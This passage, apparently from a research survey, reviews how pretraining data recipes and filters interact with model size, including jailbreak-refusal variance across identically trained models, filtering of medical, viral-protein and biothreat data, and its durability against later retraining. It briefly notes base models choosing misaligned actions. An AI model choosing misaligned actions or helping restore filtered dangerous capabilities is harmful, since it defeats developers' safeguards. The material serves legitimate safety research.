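A swap may also happen because the training settings suit one recipe better than the other. In *DataDecide* the learning rate halves between 150M and 1B, from 0.0042 to 0.0021. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that changing the learning rate can reverse a ranking even when model size stays the same. Their 125M model did better on DCLM-Baseline than on a more strictly deduplicated version of it at one learning rate, but worse at a slightly higher one. A recipe that does better at low learning rates will therefore appear to improve relative to the others as the models grow and the learning rate falls.

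They argue that researchers should tune the settings separately for each recipe before comparing recipes, as developers do with their real models, and they criticize DataDecide for using one configuration for all recipes. They propose an alternative that takes less compute, which is to train the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal. Over 23 recipes, the small models trained this way ranked the recipes with a rank correlation above 0.92 to the ranking from a larger, tuned model, compared with less than 0.75 at normal learning rates.

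That fix probably won't help much with safety questions. They explain that a tiny learning rate works because the ranking then depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles the test text. A model that has barely moved from its starting weights won't have learned to refuse requests or to stereotype people, so there would be no such behavior to measure.

### Filters that stop helping as compute grows

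In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) report the clearest case of an interaction between data and compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five versions of it using standard quality filters.

| Filter | Share of the text kept |
|---|---|
| Contains common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
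| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar filters together) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They then trained models on each version for many different lengths of time, with repeated passes through the text, and measured the average loss on three other collections of text. With a 15M-parameter model, the unfiltered text showed no sign of ever catching up with the four looser filters. From 330M parameters upward, it beat all five filters after enough training, and sooner with larger models. At the highest compute, the unfiltered text went from worst to best.

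The crossing point also depended on the amount of text. A 1B model trained on the unfiltered sample needed about one pass through 670 million tokens to overtake the same model trained on RefinedWeb, but about three passes with a 2-billion-token sample and ten with a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues used such crossing points, from models up to 7B, to estimate that the full 240-trillion-token archive would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for today's largest training runs. This is a rough guess, because it extends the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested. The crossings themselves are better supported because they recur at several model sizes and against every filter, although the paper reports no repeat runs with other seeds.

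DataDecide couldn't have found this because it gives every recipe at a given size the same number of tokens, so a strict filter isn't penalized for discarding text. In Mohri and colleagues' experiment, a filter improves the text but leaves less of it, and the loss does more harm to a large model trained for a long time. Both designs are reasonable, but DataDecide's suits a developer with more text than the model can use, while Mohri and colleagues' suits one who is running out.

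Their results concern loss and a few ability tests, and their filters remove badly written or repetitive text, not dangerous text. The results suggest that a large enough model can keep what it learns from junk separate from what it learns from good text. If so, a developer can leave junk in with little harm to the model's performance. The same ability would not make dangerous text safe to leave in, because the concern is that the model learns it.

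### What differs between two recipes

A grid shows that data matter, but not which feature of the data is responsible. C4 and DCLM-Baseline differ in their source web pages, filters, deduplication and topics, and any of these could explain a gap between models trained on them. Averages can also hide differences. Nezhurina and colleagues' 1.7B models had nearly the same average score when trained on C4 (54.8%) and on FineWeb-Edu (54.9%), but the C4 model scored 5 points higher on finishing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag), and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 10 points higher on hard science questions (ARC Challenge).

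DataDecide's variations on one collection come closer to a controlled change. Comparing Dolma with Dolma without Reddit isolates the effect of removing one source, and the three mixtures show whether a behavior changes steadily as the share of DCLM-Baseline rises. But removing Reddit removes informal writing, arguments, insults and advice all at once, and other sources take its place in the training run. A researcher could measure features of each recipe, such as the share of toxic documents, and look for those that predict the models' behavior. With 25 recipes, however, many features will vary together, and the grid can't separate their effects.

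### A safety test of the DataDecide models

The tests that Magnusson and colleagues published measure ability, and none concern safety. They are the ten multiple-choice tests, two code tests and two math tests. The models are public, however, and in the release announcement, also titled *DataDecide* (Magnusson, 2025), Magnusson invites others to run new tests on them.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks this way in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Base models aren't trained to refuse, so the researchers gave all 75 of the 1B models (25 recipes with three seeds each) the same safety post-training, twice per model with different seeds. The 150 resulting models each answered 3,212 prompts 20 times, and an automatic classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal.

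The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse. The pretraining seed within a recipe accounted for 32%, and the post-training seed for the other 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe, but both the data and chance clearly affect the failure rate.

Chance could reverse the ranking of two recipes when only one model from each was compared. Chang and colleagues found that such comparisons gave the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases, a decision accuracy of about 77% with no change in model size. So even if small and large models had the same safety ranking, a test on single runs would make it look as if size changed the ranking for almost a quarter of the pairs.

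The pretraining run affected which prompts worked much more than the recipe did. Failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.98 between two models that shared a pretraining run, 0.81 between two runs of the same recipe, and 0.78 between two different recipes. Chang and colleagues also retrained one of the 1B models twice from the same starting weights, with the same data order. The reruns' failure rates had a correlation of only about 0.84 with the original's. Small rounding differences in hardware had changed which prompts the model failed on almost as much as a different seed would have.

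Chang and colleagues tested both 150M and 300M models from only one recipe, DCLM-Baseline, so their results can't show whether the data effect on refusals depends on size. Testing the other recipes at 150M would be feasible, since post-training and testing took about 16 H200 GPU-hours per model, or about 2,400 for a full set of 150. Precision would be a bigger problem. With three base models per recipe, the standard error of a recipe's average was 2.0 points. If the small models were equally noisy, the difference between two recipes' size effects would have a standard error of about 4 points. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so most such differences would be too small to detect.

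### Grids and edited reruns compared

| | Edited rerun | Recipe-by-size grid |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Chosen words or documents | The whole training set |
| When it changes | After the checkpoint | From the first step |
| What the models share | Starting checkpoint and data order | Settings at each size |
| Example of the cost | About 4,550 A100 GPU-hours for the five Pythia pronoun reruns | About 820,000 H100 GPU-hours for DataDecide |
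| Questions it can answer | Mainly the one behind the edit | Any that a new test can ask of the saved models |

The grid takes far more compute, but other people can reuse it. A new 1B run took Chang and colleagues about 745 GPU-hours on H200s, so pretraining the 75 base models would have taken them about 56,000 GPU-hours. Post-training and testing all 25 recipes took them about 5,000 GPU-hours.

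An edited rerun shares its early training with its control, which reduces the noise in comparing them but does not remove all the noise in refusals. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2026) in which copies of one run that differed only in their last 1% of training tokens refused differently after identical post-training.

Researchers can also combine the two methods. If Dolma models trained with Reddit produced more insults than those trained without it, and the gap grew with size, researchers could rerun the training at each size where the gap appeared, removing only the Reddit posts that contain insults. This would test whether those insults were responsible. Such reruns are harder with DataDecide's models than with Pythia's, because Ai2 released the checkpoints without their training settings. Chang and colleagues had to rebuild the settings from Ai2's scripts, and confirmed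 they had the right seeds by reproducing the starting weights exactly.

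## Filtering harmful content at different model sizes

A developer who doesn't want a model to know how to make a weapon can leave the relevant text out of pretraining. Several companies have mentioned doing something like this, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found none that had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The public evidence comes from researchers who train smaller models with and without the text, and few of them have done this at more than one model size.

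Two studies filtered training data at several model sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of language models at six sizes from 61M to 1.8B parameters. They used medical knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge because models this small show too little dangerous knowledge to measure. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models at five sizes from 8M to 3B parameters.

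Three other studies change only the data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats at 6.9B parameters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, instead added toxic forum posts at 1B. Earlier, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested toxicity filters of different strictness at 1.5B.

| Study | Sizes | Training text per model | Design borrowed from |
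|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61M–1.8B | Grows with model size | GPT-2, modified |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8M–3B | About 315 billion tokens at every size | ESM-2, a published protein model |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | 550 billion tokens, filtered or not | Pythia-6.9B |
| Li and colleagues | 1B | 20 to 26 billion tokens, more with toxic text added | OLMo-1B |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5B | C4 or the Pile, minus what the filter removes | T5 |

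Each of the five studies keeps its training rules fixed while the data change. Two borrow a design from an open training run. All five train from step zero, whereas the pronoun swap resumed from a saved checkpoint. Starting from step zero is probably worth the extra computation when the goal is to remove knowledge, because Rathi and Radford's filter became about ten times less effective by their measure when they left the first 40% of training unfiltered.

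### Removing documents or removing tokens

A document filter classifies each document as medical or not and drops the medical ones. A token filter makes the same decision word by word. In one of Rathi and Radford's examples, a web page about growing vegetables indoors, only a few words about foodborne illness count as medical. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page.

Mixed pages like this one are common in their training data, a collection of educational web text where only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so half of the text the filter removed was harmless.

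The experiments included two kinds of token filter. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the text but skips them when computing the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The model still reads them as context and may learn something about them that way. Removal also skips them in the loss and replaces each one with a placeholder, which hides the word from the model but leaves gaps in the sentence.

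Labeling single tokens is harder than labeling documents. Rathi and Radford started with an existing model whose internal features other researchers had already separated out. They had a second model pick the features that correspond to medical topics, then labeled tokens by whether they activated those features. They trained a small classifier on these labels so they could label the whole training set with little compute. The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

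The comparison of the two approaches at 521M parameters covered filters that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. When both approaches worsened the model's prediction of medical text by the same amount, the token filter did less damage to its prediction of biology text, a related subject that the model was supposed to keep.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report their main result as an effective compute slowdown. Suppose training the filtered model takes compute $C_f$ and the model ends with some loss on medical text. An unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss with less compute, $C_b$. The slowdown is

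$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

To find $C_b$, they train unfiltered models at every size, plot loss on medical text against compute, and find the compute at which the curve reaches the filtered model's loss. At 1.8B parameters, the slowdown is more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns are smaller for smaller models.

These compute factors can be converted to model sizes. Each model trains on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the parameters also doubles the tokens and quadruples the compute. Cutting the compute by a factor of 7,000 therefore means cutting the parameters by the square root of 7,000, about 84. The 1.8B model with medical tokens removed predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 22M parameters. With document filtering, the factor is about 5.5, and the filtered model predicts it about as well as an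 unfiltered model of about 330M parameters.

The 22M figure is well below 61M, the smallest size in the series. The 7,000 figure must therefore come from extending the unfiltered curve below that size, unless Rathi and Radford also trained a smaller baseline (their list of settings does include a 13M model). The figure for document filtering is within the measured range, so it is more reliable.

Expressing a filter's effect as a slowdown also makes differences in loss look larger. If loss falls with compute as $C^{-0.05}$, an exponent chosen only for illustration, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 19% higher and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss 56% higher. Token removal is clearly the stronger filter, but users would not experience it as 200 times stronger.

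Tests of the models' abilities support the ranking. At 1.8B parameters, models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with no noticeable drop in other subjects except a slight one in biology. The models trained with token filtering answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford couldn't repeat the exams at smaller sizes because even the unfiltered models didn't score above chance. The evidence that the filter's effect grows with model size therefore comes only from loss.

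### The same question with proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, much as a language model learns to predict words. Biologists use these models to design proteins and to predict which mutations matter, but someone could misuse them to make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually release the models' weights, so filtering the training data has been the most common safeguard.

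Maiwald and colleagues trained each size for the same 150,000 steps at the same learning rate. This design is closer to Pythia's than to Rathi and Radford's, but stricter than Pythia's, where the learning rate changes with size. They used several filters. The table shows the effect of removing all virus proteins and the further effect of also removing closely related proteins from other organisms.

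| Size | Extra loss on virus proteins (nats) | Further loss when relatives are also removed | Change in mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8M | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35M | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150M | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650M | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3B | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The last column is the change in the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in virus proteins. On proteins from other organisms, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 nats at any size. Further training on the removed sequences restored most of the capability lost to filtering, using a modest amount of compute that increased with model size.

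They trained one model per condition, so their significance tests account only for variation between test proteins. The steady rise across model sizes is still hard to attribute to chance. If the filter had the same effect at every size and the five results differed only because of noise, they would come out in increasing order 1 time in 120.

According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend for language models from 50M to 5B parameters. The paper mainly presents a way to get the equivalent of many filtered models from a single training run, by directing what the model learns about each sensitive topic into its own removable part. It uses filtered models as the baseline.

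The gap widened with model size in both the language and protein results, although only Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text (about 30 times as much at 1.8B parameters as at 61M). In the protein series, increasing the parameter count alone widened the gap.

### Does the filter bite harder, or does the unfiltered model just improve?

Maiwald and colleagues attribute the widening gap to unfiltered models improving faster with size than filtered ones. This is the same interaction as the filter's effect growing with size, calculated from the size effects instead of the data effects. From 8M to 3B, mutation prediction on virus proteins improved by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. Filtering therefore reduced performance by about 0.125 more in the largest model than in the smallest.

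The interaction between filtering and model size is partly a floor effect, so how much we can learn from it is open to doubt. The 8M model learned so little about viruses from its training data that removing the virus data barely reduced what it knew, just as a filter could hardly lower Pythia-70M's exam score. This explains the near-zero effects in the smallest models, but not the growth in the effect from 650M to 3B, where the unfiltered models had learned a good deal.

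The unit of measurement doesn't seem to create the pattern here, though it can with percentages and log-odds. Guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids gives a loss of 3.0 nats, and the unfiltered 650M model reaches about 2.2 on virus proteins, so the loss can hardly have fallen by more than a third over that range. The gap grew about twentyfold, so measuring it as a percentage of the loss would change very little.

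For the medical models, there is a neater argument. Suppose that medical loss follows $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ without the filter and $B\,C^{-\beta}$ with it, where $C$ is compute. Setting the two equal and solving for the slowdown gives

$$S = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

If the exponents are equal, the filter raises the loss by the same percentage at every size and the slowdown stays constant. The slowdown grows with size only if $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, meaning that the filtered models gain less from extra compute. Rathi and Radford found that $\beta$ was smaller, so filtering and model size also interact when the change in loss is measured as a percentage.

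The formula also shows that a larger filtered model is still better at medicine than a smaller filtered one, as long as $\beta$ is above zero. The filtered model has the same medical loss as an unfiltered model with compute $C/S$, which grows in proportion to $C^{\beta/\alpha}$. The filtered protein models likewise got better at virus proteins as they grew. "Filtering gets more effective with scale" therefore means that the filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, not that the forbidden ability shrinks. A developer who cares about the absolute level of danger would need to measure it directly.

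Another reason for caution about the protein data is that the average hides a lot of variation between virus families. Among families with enough test sequences to judge, retroviruses account for about 78% of the extra loss at 3B. They are also the family that the unfiltered models predict best, and the only one where the loss in mutation prediction is clearly distinguishable from zero. The growth of the loss with model size may therefore reflect how well large models learn one well-documented family, and it could be much weaker for others.

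The second is leakage. At 150M parameters, removing virus proteins but not their relatives has 86% of the effect of removing both. This falls to 78% at 650M and 67% at 3B, apparently because larger models learn more from the related proteins that the narrower filter leaves in. Rathi and Radford raise a similar worry about language models, that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, so that filtering would stop becoming more effective with size and then become less effective. No such reversal has appeared in models of up to a few billion parameters, but the protein results suggest that a filter has to get broader as models grow to keep its full effect.

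### Matching the token count in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9B-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of unfiltered web text and 50 billion tokens of unfiltered midtraining data, and then trained versions on filtered data for comparison.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two technical terms from a list. The strictest version removes every flagged document, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. A milder version adds the second stage, a classifier that checks the flagged midtraining documents and clears the harmless ones, so only 5% of midtraining documents are removed.

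Filtering out 8.4% of the pretraining documents removes roughly 42 billion tokens if those documents were of average length, and probably more, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms. Training on less text would change both the content of the data and the amount of training, and a model that trains for fewer steps is usually a little worse at everything, including the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained every model on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models reach that total by going slightly past one full pass through their data, so they train on some documents twice.

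In the milder version, they also replaced the removed midtraining documents with ones that the term list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These are mostly harmless science, because the term list flags a lot of ordinary biology. Without the replacements, the filtered model would have trained on less science of every kind, and its lower score could have come from a general weakness in biology.

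The match is imperfect because repeated documents are not the same as new ones, but the alternatives also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues held the clean text constant and let the total grow, so their most toxic model trained on 28% more tokens than their clean one. Any design has to let something besides the harmful text vary, and matching the total is sensible when the question is what a model of a given size will learn from a given amount of training.

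O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but is not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% on the public version by always choosing the longest answer, and they had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore made two stricter versions. The first leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On it, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with the best available post-training safeguard. The second scores each answer separately, and on it the filtered models scored at chance. Filtering didn't lower scores on unrelated subjects.

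The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much later training on the removed subject as models whose only safeguards came after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues don't think this resistance is enough to stop a well-resourced group. Filtering also doesn't help when the information is in the prompt, since the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer.

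### Toxic text and the base model

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5B parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile, using an automatic classifier to remove documents above various toxicity scores. Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognizing it, even after fine-tuning for that task. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4 and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average. Models trained with the least toxic documents removed instead were the best at recognizing toxicity.

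The researchers acknowledge that some of the damage to question answering may come from having less text. They varied both data and model size in only one experiment, which tested the age of the training text rather than filtering. Training on text from years before or after the test data clearly hurt the 1.5B model but had no clear effect on a 20M model.

Li and colleagues studied what happens to this trade-off after post-training. They trained 1B models on C4, which is nearly free of toxic text, and added posts from the forum 4chan until they made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, with two seeds for each mixture. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained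 on 10% 4chan posts, on two sets of prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is more toxic.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
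| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The toxic text makes the model more toxic on both tests without treatment, but less toxic with every treatment. This is also an interaction, between the data and the post-training, and it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement because the effect reverses. On ToxiGen, for example, weak steering changes the data effect from +8 to −20 points.

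The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Li and colleagues chose the 10% mixture for this comparison because it did best on ToxiGen, which slightly favors it. With fine-tuning, the gain is only about 2 points, too small to establish with two seeds. In their jailbreak tests with strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of prompts for the toxic model and 46% for the clean one. With 200 prompts, that 7.5-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors. 4chan text also has its own style, slang and politics, so the comparison can't show that toxicity in particular caused the benefit.

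Their explanation is that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A concept that is rare in the training data has a direction that overlaps heavily with others, so when toxic text is rare, steering away from toxicity disturbs unrelated abilities. More toxic text gives the concept a cleaner direction. There is some direct support for this, since simple classifiers reading the model's activations recognized toxic text about one percentage point better when 25% of the training data came from 4chan.

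### Does the type of behavior explain the disagreement?

In every one of these studies, base models that saw less of the harmful text showed less of the behavior. The filtered medical models were bad at medicine, and the clean 1B model was less toxic than the mixed one. The studies differ in their goals for what happens to the model afterward. O'Brien and colleagues want it to be hard for someone else to bring the knowledge back, while Li and colleagues want it to be easy for the developer to reduce toxicity. A model with a poor internal representation of a subject may be harder to change in both directions, which would help with the first goal and hinder the second.

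O'Brien and colleagues propose that whether filtering works depends on the type of behavior. They argue that knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so filtering out those documents can keep a model from learning it. Propensities such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests don't need precise knowledge. A model can insult someone with ordinary words that no filter would remove, and it may need to have seen insults to learn not to produce them. As evidence, they tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general, and found that the filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to later tampering.

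The refusal experiment by Rathi and Radford is the best available test of this idea because it measures later control when the filtered content is purely knowledge. They taught their 1.8B models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests normally. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it didn't start refusing everyday requests. So removing knowledge did not make the model harder to control, whereas removing toxic text seems to. Rathi and Radford think the model only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't, which is much simpler than judging whether familiar words are being used to hurt someone.

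But two other findings from the same paper don't fit a clean division between knowledge and propensity. The model trained with document filtering, which had also lost medical knowledge, did poorly on the refusal task and refused everyday requests nearly as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford also found that small models trained with token filtering could recognize medicine but were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease.

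This suggests a different explanation, that what matters is how fine a distinction the developer needs the finished model to make. A model can refuse everything about a subject without knowing the subject, because that takes only a coarse distinction. It needs a finer one to tell a slur from a quotation of a slur, or a vaccine researcher's question from a dangerous one about the same virus. If so, a developer who filters out dangerous biology but wants the model to answer legitimate questions close to it may run into the problem that Longpre and colleagues found with toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one, so that no single model has to make the distinction.

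Filtering can also reduce a disposition, at least in base models. The 6.9B models of Tice and colleagues chose misaligned actions less often when discussion of AI systems was removed from their training data. Nobody seems to have tested the two explanations directly by filtering a body of knowledge and a disposition out of the same dataset, putting all the resulting models through the same post-training, and measuring coarse and fine control of each.

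Model size is an even bigger gap on the disposition side. The pronoun swap is the main experiment that changes data related to a disposition at several sizes, and its larger models responded more. Nobody has varied the toxic share that way, although Li and colleagues' explanation makes a prediction. If a model has to fit $N$ concepts into $M$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

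$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)\,M}},$$

which is close to $1/\sqrt{M}$ when there are far more concepts than dimensions. A model four times as wide could therefore have half as much overlap. If overlap is what makes a clean model hard to steer, larger models should need less toxic text to reach the same degree of control, and the best share would fall below the 10% that Li and colleagues found at 1B.
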